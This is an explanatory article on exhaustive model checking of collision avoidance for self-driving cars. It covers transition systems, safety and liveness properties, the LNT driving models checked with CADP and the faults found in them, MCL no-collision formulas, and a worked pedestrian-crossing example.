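# Exhaustive model checking of collision avoidance in self-driving cars

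## What model checking is and why it is applied to self-driving cars

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether every behaviour of a finite model has a stated property. For a self-driving car, the model contains the car, a map and the obstacles around it, such as buildings, pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. The main property to check is that the car never hits any of them. A program called a model checker works through every situation that the model can reach. It then either reports that none of these situations is a collision or gives a sequence of moves that ends in one. Engineers have long used the method on communication protocols, hardware circuits and software with many parts running at once.

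### What driving and simulation leave out

Developers usually gain confidence in a car by driving it and simulating it. Each test drive or simulator run follows one sequence of moves by the car and the obstacles. *Formally Modeling Autonomous Vehicles in LNT for Simulation and Testing* (Marsso, Mateescu and colleagues, 2022) notes that dangerous sequences seldom occur in real traffic, so developers commonly reproduce them in a simulator. Someone still has to choose which sequences to run, and there are a great many. A pedestrian who may step forward, step back or stand still at each of twenty instants has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of moves. A simulator that ran a thousand of them per second would need about forty days to finish, and adding a second such pedestrian would square the number of sequences.

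Some faults also appear only when several conditions coincide. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car with three components, each simple in isolation. A planner draws the path. A safety system brakes hard when the car strays from the path and comes too close to an obstacle. A steering controller limits how fast the wheels turn at low speed, to protect the mechanism. The car has to make a tight turn out of a side road into traffic, facing a concrete barrier. Because of the steering limit it cannot follow the turn, so it heads towards the barrier and the safety system brakes. Slowing down makes the steering limit even stricter, and the car can end up stuttering in the middle of the intersection. The cause was an unfortunate choice of parameters in an otherwise sound design. To find the fault, a test team would have had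 to try that kind of turn at that speed with those parameters.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1969, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs" (quoted in Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*).

### States, actions and choices

The usual mathematical form of the model is a labelled transition system, or LTS. Garavel, Mateescu and Smarandache, in *Parallel State Space Construction for Model-Checking*, define it as a tuple M = (S, A, T, s₀), where

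- S is the set of states,
- A is the set of actions, which serve as labels,
- T ⊆ S × A × S is the transition relation, and
- s₀ ∈ S is the initial state.

A triple (s, a, s′) in T means that the system can go from state s to state s′ by performing action a. In a driving model, a state records where the car and each obstacle are and which moves each of them has left. Actions are events such as a step by the pedestrian, a turn by the car or a collision. The state space is the set of all states that the model can reach from s₀.

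Some definitions also label the states. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues label each state with the elementary true-or-false statements that hold in it. Their introductory example, taken from a textbook by Baier and Katoen, is a traffic light with two states and a single action that switches between them. The statement "the light is green" holds in only one of the states.

Several transitions may leave the same state, even with the same label. This is called nondeterminism, and modellers use it wherever someone other than the car decides what happens next. In the models that Marsso and colleagues wrote in the language LNT, for example, an obstacle can have a "random" move, which stands for any of the moves open to it at that point. The checker follows all of these moves rather than picking one by chance, so it checks the case where a pedestrian turns back halfway across the road as thoroughly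 as the case where the pedestrian keeps walking.

### Building a scene from separate processes

Nobody writes down the transitions of a whole street scene by hand. The modeller describes each actor or component as a small process with its own LTS, and a tool computes the combined system. Mateescu (2008), in *Model Checking of Action-Based Concurrent Systems*, a set of lectures by one of the developers of the CADP toolbox, gives the rules for two processes. A combined state is a pair (s₁, s₂). Let L be the set of actions on which the processes must synchronise. Then:

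- if a is not in L and process 1 can go from s₁ to s₁′ by a, the pair can go from (s₁, s₂) to (s₁′, s₂);
- if a is not in L and process 2 can go from s₂ to s₂′ by a, the pair can go from (s₁, s₂) to (s₁, s₂′);
- if a is in L and both processes can perform it, the pair goes from (s₁, s₂) to (s₁′, s₂′) in one joint step.

A process that is ready for a shared action has to wait until its partner is ready too. Processes also use shared actions to exchange data, for example when a pedestrian process passes its new position to the process that keeps the map.

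Actions outside L interleave. Each action is indivisible and only one happens at a time, so if the car can perform a and the pedestrian can independently perform b, the combined system contains both orders, a then b and b then a. The order can affect the outcome in a driving model, because a car that passes the crossing before the pedestrian steps out is in a different situation from one that arrives just after.

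Synchronisation can reduce the number of states a system can reach. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues model two traffic lights at a junction, each with its own switching action and both starting on red. Because the lights switch independently, the combined system has all 2 × 2 = 4 states, including one in which both lights are green. If the lights instead share a single switching action and one starts on green, every switch changes both lights, and the system alternates between two states, each with exactly one green light. Larger systems shrink in the same way. Mateescu's lectures use the example of Peterson's algorithm, a protocol that keeps two programs from using a shared resource at the same time. Its variables and program positions allow 392 combinations, but the system can reach only about 50 of them.

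### Safety and liveness

Model checking determines whether a model has a given property. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define an execution as an infinite sequence of states (one that terminates repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A system has the property if all its executions belong to the set. They used these definitions to formalize the distinction between safety and liveness properties, which Leslie Lamport had drawn informally in 1977.

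A safety property rules out something bad, such as a collision. What makes it a safety property is that the bad thing happens at an identifiable point and that nothing afterwards can repair it. In symbols, P is a safety property if, for every execution σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every continuation β, where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write "no collision" as

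□ (FP(x, θ) ∩ Obs = ∅),

where □ means "always", FP(x, θ) is the patch of ground that the car covers at position x and heading θ, and Obs is the ground that the obstacles cover.

A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as arrival at the destination. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has a continuation β such that αβ is in P. Driving needs both safety and liveness properties, because a parked car that no obstacle runs into never collides but also never reaches its destination. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "reach the destination without hitting anything" is the intersection of "never hit anything" and "eventually reach the destination".

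The distinction also determines what a counterexample looks like. A collision happens after finitely many moves, so the checker can return those moves and an engineer can replay them. Only a complete execution can show that the car never arrives, such as one in which it circles the block forever.

### The search

Garavel and colleagues use two sets of states in the basic procedure for checking a safety property. V contains the states that the search has found but not yet expanded, and E contains the states that it has expanded.

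1. Put the initial state s₀ in V.
2. Take a state s out of V, put it in E, and compute every transition that leaves s.
3. If one of these transitions violates the property, stop and report the path from s₀ that led there.
4. Put each target state in V, unless it is already in V or E.
5. Go back to step 2. If V is empty, stop: the model has the property.

The property to check is that the two independent traffic lights are never green together. The search starts from red–red and finds green–red and red–green. From green–red it reaches red–red, which it has already visited, and green–green, which violates the property. The counterexample consists of two actions, switching one light and then the other. With the shared switching action, the search finds two states and stops because there are no new ones to explore.

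The procedure must end because there are finitely many states and none enters V twice. It still covers infinitely many, infinitely long executions, since the lights can keep switching forever. This works because the possible next moves depend only on the present state, not on how the system reached it. When a second route reaches a known state, the checker doesn't need to explore what follows again. For example, the pedestrian with 3.5 billion possible sequences of moves can be in only 2t + 1 positions after t instants, from t steps back to t steps forward. Summed over t = 0 to 20, that is 441 combinations of time and place, so the checker expands 441 states where the simulator needed 3.5 billion runs.

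Some safety properties concern the order of events, for example that the car always gives way before it enters a junction, and these can't be judged from a single state. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, represent such a property as a small automaton that reads the execution as it unfolds and gets stuck when the bad thing happens. A checker can run this automaton in step with the model and search the combined states in the same way as before. For liveness, the checker looks for a reachable loop in which the good thing never occurs, because an infinite execution of a finite model must return to some state.

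The method's main limitation is memory. The search must store every state in E to avoid expanding the same states repeatedly, and the number of states grows very fast with each extra actor, which is known as the state explosion problem. Enumerative checkers store states one by one, whereas symbolic checkers store a compact formula that describes a whole set of them. A checker may also test the property on the fly, while generating the state space, and so find a collision without building the rest.

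An exhaustive search covers only the behavior that the model allows. If the model lets pedestrians walk but not run, the search covers every way they can walk, but passing the check doesn't show that the car would avoid a child who runs into the road. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues state explicitly that the guarantees apply to the model, not the actual system.

### The main tools

Model checkers differ mainly in the kind of model they take as input. Researchers at Inria in Grenoble have developed CADP since the 1980s. It takes descriptions of communicating processes, now mostly written in LNT, a language that combines ordinary programming constructs with the mathematics of process calculi. Interviewed by Huisman and Könighofer (2023) for *On The Long-Run Development of Formal Verification Tools*, CADP's developers counted 50 tools in the toolbox and described CADP and SPIN as the two oldest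 model checkers still in use. CADP produces a labelled transition system (LTS) in which only the labels are visible. A property can therefore refer to a collision only if the modeller represents it as an action or puts the relevant contents of the state into a label. SPIN takes models written in Promela, and its properties refer to the contents of states along a single execution.

UPPAAL, developed by Uppsala University and Aalborg University, checks models written as networks of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. The clocks let a modeller specify, for example, that braking takes between two and three seconds. Version 5 also offers statistical model checking, which estimates a system's performance from sampled runs and is therefore not exhaustive.

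NuSMV and its successor nuXmv take symbolic transition systems, in which the modeller declares variables and writes formulas for their initial values and permitted changes. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), which covers part of the open-source driving software Autoware, cites a study in which Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner used NuSMV to verify a vehicle control system. PRISM takes models with probabilities on their transitions and can compute how likely an event is. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) cites a typical application, an analysis of how reliably satellite positioning is available to aircraft.

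### How widely researchers use each method

Model checking is one of the formal methods, which are mathematically rigorous ways of specifying and verifying systems. Azaiez and colleagues surveyed the use of formal methods on autonomous robots, including cars, aircraft and boats. They narrowed 20,764 search results for the years 2007 to 2024 to 181 papers. The counts below overlap.

| Method | What it involves | Papers |
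|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Searching all behaviours of a model | 130 |
| Runtime verification | Monitoring the running system for violations | 24 |
| Theorem proving | Deriving the property by logical proof | 18 |
| Plan synthesis | Computing a plan that has the property by construction | 17 |
| Control synthesis | Computing a controller that has the property by construction | 15 |
| Specification alone | Stating requirements in a formal language | 6 |
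| Combined methods | Using two or more different formal methods | 31 |

Of the surveyed papers, 117 describe the system with state-transition models, and 90 state the required properties in temporal logic, the family of notations that includes □. Another 21 use probabilistic versions of temporal logic. Only five describe the system in a process algebra, the tradition from which LNT comes. The Grenoble models are therefore unusual in being written in LNT, but the LTS that CADP generates from them is a state-transition model, the common kind.

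Model checking's lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Azaiez and colleagues searched for model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving by name, and they warn that this may have inflated all three relative to methods they did not name.

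## Modelling the car, the road and every allowed obstacle move

Marsso and colleagues published two LNT models of a self-driving car, each with its complete code. In the control model, the car plans a route through a town and replans when an obstacle gets in the way. In the perception model, the car follows a fixed list of moves, and the model computes what its laser scanner would detect. The models need different maps because planning a route requires only streets and crossroads, while testing the scanner also requires positions, sizes and lines of sight. Leaving out unneeded detail also keeps the state space smaller.

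The control model is older than the perception model. Lina Marsso's 2019 doctoral thesis contains the original version, written in GRL, a language for systems whose components each run in lockstep internally but exchange messages without a common clock. *Asynchronous Testing of Synchronous Components in GALS Systems* (Marsso, Mateescu, Parissis and Serwe, 2019) gives autonomous cars as an example of such a system and uses the model to illustrate a testing method. The group later translated the model into LNT and derived the perception model from it. Anyone can download both models from *AutoVehicles* (Marsso, Mateescu and colleagues, 2022), a page in the MARS workshop's model repository, under a licence that bars commercial use.

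### LNT as a language

Garavel (2026) points out in *Guidelines for Producing Concise LNT Models* that LNT has explicit loops and direct assignments to variables, which many process calculi lack. Process calculi are small mathematical notations for concurrent systems. An LNT process communicates through gates, named points where two or more processes perform an action together and may exchange values. The gates on which processes must meet correspond to the set L of shared actions in the rules for combining two processes.

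The driving models rely mainly on three constructs. The operator `par` runs processes in parallel and lists the gates they share. The operator `select`, written as `alt` in Garavel's 2026 models, offers several continuations, and the checker follows all of them. The expression `any` stands for an arbitrary value of a type, optionally restricted by a condition, and the checker tries every allowed value.

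Before the search, LNT's compiler checks for design mistakes, such as synchronisations that are likely to cause a deadlock (a state from which nothing further can happen). A second tool translates the model into LOTOS, an older standard language, and CADP generates the labelled transition system from the translation.

### A town of streets and crossroads

The map in the control model is a directed graph whose nodes are crossroads and whose edges are streets. The published example has nine crossroads in a three-by-three grid. Ten of the roads between them are two-way and two are one-way, which makes 22 edges because each direction of a two-way road is a separate edge.

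The model has no lanes, speeds or positions within a street, so an actor fills the whole edge that it is on. A modeller can gain some precision by splitting a long street into several edges. Each move takes an actor onto an edge that starts where its current edge ends. The car collides with an obstacle if both are on the same edge, which the code checks by comparing the crossroads where the two edges start and end. A car driving from crossroads 0 to crossroads 1 therefore can't hit a cyclist riding along the same road from 1 to 0, so the model leaves out head-on collisions with someone on the wrong side of a two-way road.

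Four processes running in parallel make up the car:

- The GPS stores the street that the car is on and sends it on request.
- The radar receives the perception grid, which in this model is a list of occupied streets, and passes it on if it has changed. The list covers only the streets that lead out of the crossroads ahead.
- The decision controller computes an itinerary, a list of turns that leads to the destination.
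- The action controller carries out the itinerary one turn at a time.

A fifth process, the map manager, belongs to the environment. It keeps the true positions of all actors and distributes them.

### From a perceived obstacle to a new itinerary

The example configuration has two obstacles: a baby called Lily on Sackville Street and a cyclist called Theo on Princess Street. Sackville Street runs from crossroads 1 to crossroads 4. Suppose the car is on Coronation Street, heading for crossroads 1, and its itinerary continues into Sackville Street, where Lily has not appeared yet. One cycle of messages then runs as follows.

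1. Lily appears on Sackville Street, and her process reports the position to the map manager.
2. The map manager sends the radar a new list of the occupied streets that lead out of crossroads 1. It also sends the obstacles an update of each other's positions.
3. The radar compares the list with the previous one, finds a difference and passes the new list to the action controller.
4. The action controller drops its itinerary and asks the decision controller for one that avoids the streets on the list.
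5. The decision controller asks the GPS for the car's street. If this is the destination, it performs the action `ARRIVAL` and the run ends. Otherwise it searches the graph and returns a list of turns.
6. The action controller sends the first turn to the map manager, which moves the car, checks for a collision and sends out the new position and a new grid.

If the decision controller finds no route, it returns an empty itinerary. The action controller then waits for the grid to change before it requests another itinerary.

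### Driving on an outdated grid

The car can act on an outdated grid and collide as a result. The reason lies in a choice that the action controller faces whenever it has an itinerary to carry out. In outline it looks like this:

```
select
   CAR_MOVE (next turn)     -- drive on
[] CURRENT_GRID (?grid)     -- accept a new grid, then replan
[] COLLISION (?street)      -- stop for good
end select
```

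Suppose the cycle has reached the end of step 2. The radar is ready to send the grid with Lily on it, and the map manager has sent all its updates and is ready for the next move. `CAR_MOVE` and `CURRENT_GRID` are now both possible, and `select` gives neither priority, so in one of the runs the checker explores, the car moves first. It turns into Sackville Street on the old itinerary, and the map manager reports a collision. Marsso and colleagues were aware of the problem and wrote in a code comment that accepting the grid should take priority over moving the car.

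The car can make at most one move in this way for each grid that is waiting. The radar can't accept a newer grid until it has handed over the one it holds, and the map manager has to deliver a grid after every move, so after one more move the whole model waits until the action controller takes the grid from the radar. But one move is enough to enter an occupied street. Giving the grid priority would prevent such moves, because the map manager accepts no further move until it has sent the latest grid to the radar.

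The GPS can lag too. After a turn, the action controller may request a new itinerary before the map manager has sent the GPS the car's new street. The decision controller then plans from the previous street, and the car takes a turn meant for a crossroads it has already passed.

The published code also allows a collision when the grid is up to date, apparently because of a slip. An edge consists of a start, a label and an end, so the map lists Sackville Street as (1, Sackville, 4). When Lily is there, the map manager enters her in the grid as (1, Lily, 4). The route search compares complete edges to decide whether a street is on the list to avoid. Because the labels differ, the edges never match and the search rules out no streets. A function used elsewhere in the code compares only the crossroads and would have worked here. Even with that repair, the car could drive into an occupied destination,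 because the search returns a route as soon as it finds the destination, without checking whether anything is there.

These faults do limited harm to test generation, because its purpose is to reach collisions. Anyone who wanted to prove that replanning prevents collisions would have to fix the faults first.

### A finer map for the laser scanner

The perception model replaces the graph with a grid of ten by ten cells. Each cell is free or contains either the car or an obstacle. An obstacle has a name, a rectangle of one or more cells, a speed of up to three cells per move, a direction, and a flag that records whether it blocks the scanner's view. Buildings and vehicles block the view, but pedestrians and poles do not. The car always occupies one cell.

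In the published example, buildings stand at the four corners of a crossroads. Another vehicle drives north ahead of the car, and a pedestrian walks east across their path. The car waits for two moves and then drives north.

The perception grid is now a picture of the five-by-five block of cells around the car. It represents what a LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser light, would ideally report. Here is such a grid for a car with a vehicle directly in front of it and a pedestrian who has just appeared on the right:

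```
F U U U F
F F O F N
F F C F F
F F F F F
F F F F F
```

C is the car, F is a free cell, and O is a cell with an obstacle that blocks the view. T is a cell with an obstacle that doesn't block the view, such as a pedestrian. U is an unknown cell, either hidden or beyond the edge of the map. If the same place was free in the previous grid, O becomes M and T becomes N.

The model computes which cells are hidden from the eight cells that touch the car. An obstacle in one of these hides three cells behind it, unless the scanner can see past it. The vehicle in the example hides the three middle cells of the top row, and a vehicle on the diagonal would hide the corner of the grid and the two cells next to it. The letters M and N do not prove that the obstacle itself has moved, because the grid travels with the car. A building also becomes M when the car drives towards it and it enters a part of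 the view that was free before. *Using Formal Conformance Testing to Generate Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Horel, Laugier and colleagues, 2022), which uses a version of this model for simulator tests, therefore describes the marking as a way to detect moves by the car or by obstacles.

The car does not use its perception grid. The process that moves it receives the grid and the true map, discards the grid, and takes the next move from its list, so the car keeps driving even if a pedestrian steps out. Marsso and colleagues argue that a predetermined or random trajectory is enough for testing perception, because the test concerns what the scanner should report at each position. A collision in this model therefore identifies a combination of movements in which a real car would have needed to react, but it does not show whether a planner would have braked.

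### The map manager and the end of a run

As in the control model, a map manager keeps the true positions. It sends the current map to every obstacle, and each obstacle uses it to compute its next move, then reports its old and new positions. The car reports its moves in the same way. A separate scheduler process ensures that all the obstacles move before the car in each time step.

Three events can mark an ending:

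- **Arrival.** The car has carried out its whole list of moves. In the perception model this is all that arrival means, since there is no destination to compare with the car's position.
- **Collision.** The car has moved onto a cell that contains an obstacle. The map manager performs the action `COLLISION` with the name of the obstacle, such as the pedestrian, and processes no further moves.
- **Obstacles finished.** An obstacle has used up its list. It stays where it is, and the car can still run into it.

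In the version that Horel and colleagues used, only arrival and collision stop a run, so no run contains both. Finished obstacles can matter more in the control model. If they block every route to the destination, the car waits forever, which is a deadlock.

A collision can go unrecorded when the car moves more than one cell at a time. The code is meant to stop the car at the first cell that isn't free, but it looks for that cell on the map that the map manager sent after the car's previous move, before the obstacles moved. For example, a car in column 6, row 5 drives two cells north to row 3, and in the same time step a pedestrian steps into row 4 of that column. The old map still shows row 4 as free, so the car drives over the pedestrian and continues to row 3. The map manager checks only the cell where the move ends, finds it free and reports no collision.

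This case does not arise in the simplest run of the published example, because the pedestrian walks along row 3 and the car, which starts in row 9 and moves two cells at a time, lands on that row. If the pedestrian walked one row further south, the same model could miss the accident. A modeller could prevent this by checking every cell along the car's path against the current map.

### How random moves become choices

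Each obstacle has a list of moves, and each entry is either a specific move or the word `random`. In the perception model, `random` lets the obstacle move up, down, left or right, or stay put. The code allows every direction except the diagonals, and CADP creates a transition for each allowed direction. The state therefore has up to five outgoing transitions when the restraint on random moves far from the car does not apply.

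An obstacle may postpone its next move, so even a list without random entries doesn't fix when the moves happen. The pedestrian in the example has six moves to the right. At each of the first six time steps, the pedestrian can take the next move or wait. This gives 2⁶ = 64 possible timings, and whether the car hits the pedestrian depends on which one occurs.

In the control model, an obstacle makes a random move by leaving the scene or turning into any street that starts at the next crossroads. Lily and Theo both head for crossroads 4, from which two streets lead out, so each can take either street or leave. If the chosen street is occupied, the obstacle waits and keeps the move for later. In the perception model a blocked obstacle also stays where it is, but the move counts as used.

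When an obstacle leaves, the published code moves it to a placeholder edge from crossroads 0 to crossroads 1, which are also the endpoints of Coronation Street. The collision check compares only endpoints, so it can report that the car has hit an obstacle on Coronation Street that is supposed to have left. An engineer would notice this false alarm when replaying the counterexample. A missed collision is harder to discover because it produces no counterexample.

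The model assigns no probabilities to these choices, so it does not show which moves are more common. A modeller has to add probabilities to compare scenarios by how likely a collision is, as Horel, Ledent and colleagues (2025) do in *Assessing Test Scenarios for Autonomous Driving Using Probabilistic Model Checking*.

### What the obstacles cannot do

A proof that no collision is reachable applies to real traffic only if the model is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every move real obstacles can make. The driving models aren't, because they restrict the obstacles in several ways.

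| Restriction | Model | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Each obstacle has a fixed number of moves | Both | Anything the obstacle would do after its last move, such as stepping back into the road |
| Obstacles move only onto free streets or cells | Both | Obstacles that drive into the car, and crashes between obstacles |
| Each actor occupies one cell | Perception, in the version for simulator tests | Long vehicles, and a vehicle that straddles two lanes |
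| Each obstacle has one speed | Perception | A pedestrian who breaks into a run |
| Random moves are never diagonal | Perception | A pedestrian who unexpectedly cuts across a corner |
| Obstacles that leave the map stay away | Perception | Someone who steps out of the scene and comes back |

The limit on the number of moves is the easiest to remove. In the perception model, an obstacle can restart its list when it reaches the end. A list containing only `random` then produces a new choice each time, so the obstacle can keep moving unpredictably until the car finishes.

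Horel and colleagues give each actor a single cell and let it turn freely, so a lorry can turn as sharply as a pedestrian. They suggest that a refined model could require a minimum number of cells for a turn. The grid is only ten cells across, so two actors in neighbouring cells might be almost touching or a comfortable distance apart. A finer grid would distinguish these cases but require more computation.

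By far the most important restriction is that obstacles move only onto free cells. In both models the map manager checks for collisions only when the car moves, so every recorded collision is one in which the car runs into something. Neither model can represent a driver who fails to brake and hits the car from behind, or a cyclist who rides into its side. If the car stops in the middle of a junction, the traffic goes around it or waits. In one configuration that Horel and colleagues tested, the car is stationary at a crossroads and three obstacles move around it without a collision. The rules for obstacles guarantee that result, so it is not evidence that stopping there is safe.

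Marsso and colleagues introduced the restriction to obtain relevant scenarios, and a developer would learn little from a test in which a pedestrian deliberately walks into a stationary car. But the restriction also excludes accidents to which the car contributes, for example when it pulls out in front of a lorry that can't stop in time. Even in the T-junction configuration, where another vehicle ignores the priority rules and a collision follows, the model registers the collision only when the car moves onto the other vehicle's cell. To cover the remaining cases, a modeller would have to let obstacles enter the car's cell and add a collision check for their moves. The checker would then report many more collisions, and someone would have to separate those the car could have avoided from the rest.

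The published perception model breaks its own rule only when an obstacle moves down the map, because the code tests the cell above the obstacle instead of the cell below. The obstacle can therefore move onto an occupied cell, including the car's. The map manager doesn't check obstacle moves for collisions, so it overwrites the car's entry on the map with the obstacle. If the car then moves to a free cell, the model never records a collision. The same error prevents an obstacle from moving down to a free cell when the cell above it is occupied.

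### Current advice on writing LNT models

The faulty test for downward moves sits in a function that repeats almost the same lines for each direction, and the line in question is identical to the one for upward moves. It looks like a copying error. Garavel warns against such repetition because it is easy to create and expensive to maintain, and gives four pieces of advice for avoiding it:

- Put definitions that several models need into shared modules.
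- Write one process with parameters instead of several similar processes.
- Where the branches of a choice end with the same steps, write those steps once, after the choice.
- Use loops and assignments instead of processes that call themselves.

These changes reduced a model of the Algorand blockchain's consensus protocol from 769 lines of code to 250. The driving models already follow much of this advice. They use one obstacle process for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and a small separate module for each configuration. However, their code for the different directions doesn't follow it.

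After each change, Garavel used CADP to confirm that the old and new versions were strongly bisimilar, meaning that each can match any step of the other with a step of the same label, and the states they reach are again strongly bisimilar. This equivalence takes into account when a choice is made. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb and then chooses between crossing and turning back is not equivalent to one who chooses before stepping off, although both can produce the same sequences of moves. Steps shared at the end of two branches can therefore be merged safely, but steps shared at the beginning generally cannot. The check would not have revealed the faulty test for downward moves, because it only shows that a rewrite has preserved the model's behaviour, including its errors.

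## Stating and checking that no collision can happen

A collision is an action in the LNT models, so the property that no collision can happen is a statement about sequences of actions. CADP's model checker takes such statements in MCL (Model Checking Language), a temporal logic whose formulas can also inspect the values in a label, such as the name of an obstacle. The property fits on one line:

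```
[ true* . { COLLISION ... } ] false
```

### How to read the formula

- `{ COLLISION ... }` matches any transition whose label starts with the gate name `COLLISION`. The three dots stand for whatever values follow. These are the obstacle's name in the perception model and the street in the control model.
- `true`, inside the square brackets, matches any action. The star allows any number of repetitions, including none, so `true*` matches every finite sequence of actions.
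- The dot means "followed by". `true* . { COLLISION ... }` therefore matches every sequence that ends in a collision, whatever happened before.
- The square brackets mean "after every such sequence". `[R] P` holds in a state if P holds in every state that a sequence matching R can reach from there.
- `false`, outside the brackets, is a condition on states that no state meets.

The formula thus requires every state that follows a collision to meet an impossible condition, so the formula holds only if no such state exists. The model has the property if the formula holds in its initial state.

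Angle brackets mean "after some such sequence". The formula `< true* . { COLLISION ... } > true` holds if at least one run ends in a collision, so it is the negation of the no-collision formula. An engineer can also check only for collisions with the pedestrian by writing the label as `{ COLLISION ?who:String where who = "PEDESTRIAN" }`, where the variable `who` stores the obstacle's name.

An equivalent way to write the property shows how a program can evaluate it:

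```
nu X . ( [ { COLLISION ... } ] false and [ true ] X )
```

This defines X as the largest set of states in which the next action cannot be a collision and every action leads to a state in X. A checker can compute X by starting with all the states and removing those with an outgoing collision transition. It then removes every state with a transition to a removed state, and repeats this step until nothing changes. An on-the-fly checker reaches the same verdict by searching forwards from the initial state.

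### Properties published for the LNT models

Marsso and colleagues give two MCL properties of the control model, and neither is the no-collision formula. One requires the car's position to be updated correctly after each move. In outline, with `quiet` for any action other than a car move or a position update, it is:

```
[ true* .
  { UPDATE_POSITION ?old:String } . quiet* .
  { CAR_MOVE ?turn:String } . quiet* .
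  { UPDATE_POSITION ?new:String
      where not (Consistent_Move (old, turn, new)) }
] false
```

The function `Consistent_Move` lists the combinations that the map allows. Suppose the car is on Coronation Street, heading for crossroads 1, and makes the move `turned_n (2)`. Counting starts at zero, so the car takes the third street that the map lists as leaving crossroads 1, which is Sackville Street. If the next position update contains any other street, the formula fails.

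This formula checks only the model's record-keeping, so a car that hit Lily every time could still satisfy it. It also fails to detect the delay that lets the decision controller plan from the previous street, because the controller's request for a position counts as a `quiet` action, which the formula allows between the move and the update.

The other property is that every run eventually ends in one of three ways: the car arrives, it collides, or all obstacles finish their moves. If `TERMINATE` stands for any of these three actions, the formula is `not < not TERMINATE > @`. The sign `@` means that the step in angle brackets repeats forever, so the formula forbids an infinite sequence of actions without a `TERMINATE`.

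A run that gets stuck before any ending is not infinite, so the formula doesn't forbid it. Marsso and colleagues therefore point out that it expresses the property correctly only if the model has no deadlocks. A separate formula can check this:

```
[ true* ] < true > true
```

After any sequence of actions, some further action must be possible. In the published code, the model repeats an internal action forever after an arrival or a collision, so these normal endings don't count as deadlocks.

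Anyone who repeats the check on the published control model has to adapt it. The code has no action for obstacles that have finished, and it calls the arrival `ARRIVAL`, while the property's description calls it `ARRIVED`. A blocked obstacle also performs an internal action and tries again, without limit. Strictly speaking, these retries can form an infinite sequence with no ending, so the formula would fail on the published code unless the engineer first removed such loops.

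Horel and colleagues report checking that, in the version of the perception model that generates simulator tests, every run eventually ends in a collision or an arrival. This is expected, because the car has a finite list of moves.

A collision counts as a proper ending under both properties about endings, and none of the three properties described here requires the car to avoid anything. That fits the purpose of the models, since a configuration designed to produce collisions ought to fail the no-collision formula. Marsso and colleagues say they verified further properties for the older GRL version of the control model, and refer to *Asynchronous Testing of Synchronous Components in GALS Systems* for them.

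### A crossing worked by hand

A much smaller model shows what the no-collision formula does and doesn't establish. A car drives from cell 0 to cell 4, one cell per tick, and waits if the next cell is occupied. A pedestrian stands on the kerb beside cell 2. At each tick the pedestrian stays still or takes one step. The first step leads into cell 2 and the second to the far side. The pedestrian moves first in each tick, so the car reacts to the pedestrian's new position.

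We assume for now that the pedestrian never steps into a cell the car occupies. The table lists every situation that can occur before the car arrives. "2, kerb" means the car is in cell 2 and the pedestrian is on the kerb.

| Now | Pedestrian stays | Pedestrian steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0, kerb | 1, kerb | 1, on the road |
| 1, kerb | 2, kerb | 1, on the road |
| 1, on the road | 1, on the road | 2, far side |
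| 2, kerb | 3, kerb | not allowed |
| 3, kerb | 4, kerb | 4, on the road |
| 2, far side | 3, far side | no step left |
| 3, far side | 4, far side | no step left |

The seven rows contain 11 transitions. The car can arrive with the pedestrian on the kerb, on the road behind the car or on the far side. These three states bring the total to 10. No transition is a collision, so the no-collision formula holds.

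If the pedestrian can step into an occupied cell, the entry "not allowed" becomes a collision, and the model has 12 transitions. In the counterexample, "stay, stay, step", the car drives to cell 1 and then to cell 2, and the pedestrian walks into the car. The backward computation first removes the state "2, kerb", then "1, kerb", which leads to it, and then the initial state "0, kerb". In the other seven states of the original model, the danger has passed or the car can detect it and wait.

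The car could have prevented this collision. A more cautious car stops in cell 1 and doesn't enter cell 2 until the pedestrian has reached the far side. Its model has only 6 states and 8 transitions. No collision is possible, even if the pedestrian is willing to walk into cars.

The cautious car's problem is that it waits in cell 1 forever if the pedestrian never crosses, perhaps because the pedestrian is waiting for a bus. The first car might never arrive either, since the pedestrian might stand in cell 2 forever. But if every pedestrian who starts to cross eventually finishes, the first car always arrives unless it collides, while the cautious car can still wait forever for someone who never starts.

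A weaker property is that the car can always still arrive. If the move into cell 4 has the label `ARRIVAL`, the formula is:

```
[ (not { ARRIVAL })* ] < true* . { ARRIVAL } > true
```

At every point before the car arrives, some continuation must lead to its arrival. The cautious car has this property with either pedestrian, because the pedestrian can decide to cross at any point. The formula requires only that arrival remain possible and sets no limit on the wait.

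No other driving policy solves the problem in this model. To get past the crossing, the car has to spend one tick in cell 2, and a pedestrian who is still on the kerb can step into that cell at the next tick. To rule out a collision, the car has to wait for the pedestrian to cross, which may never happen.

### Avoiding collisions as a group task

This pedestrian can enter only one cell, so the car has somewhere safe to wait. If obstacles can enter any cell, they can hit even a parked car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, examined how this affects a car's obligations, using a logic that separates what will happen from what the car can guarantee and what it ought to do.

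In this logic, an action is the set of futures that remain possible once the car has taken it. The car "sees to it" that A happens if A is true in all of these futures, whatever other road users do. The designer also assigns values to futures. One action is better than another if it leads to better futures regardless of what other road users do, and an action is optimal if no other action is better. The car has an obligation to bring about A if every optimal action guarantees A. It may still violate this obligation by choosing a worse action.

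Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied the logic to a published controller for merging onto a highway, cruising and exiting. No cars collide if they all use this controller, but the model allows another driver to be reckless, so a collision is reachable from almost every state. Their program confirmed that some future is free of collisions. It also found that the car is obliged to avoid collisions forever only in the state where it has given up on entering the highway. In every other state, each action leaves open a future with a collision, so the car can't guarantee that there will be none. The obligation to avoid a collision in the next step failed for the same reason.

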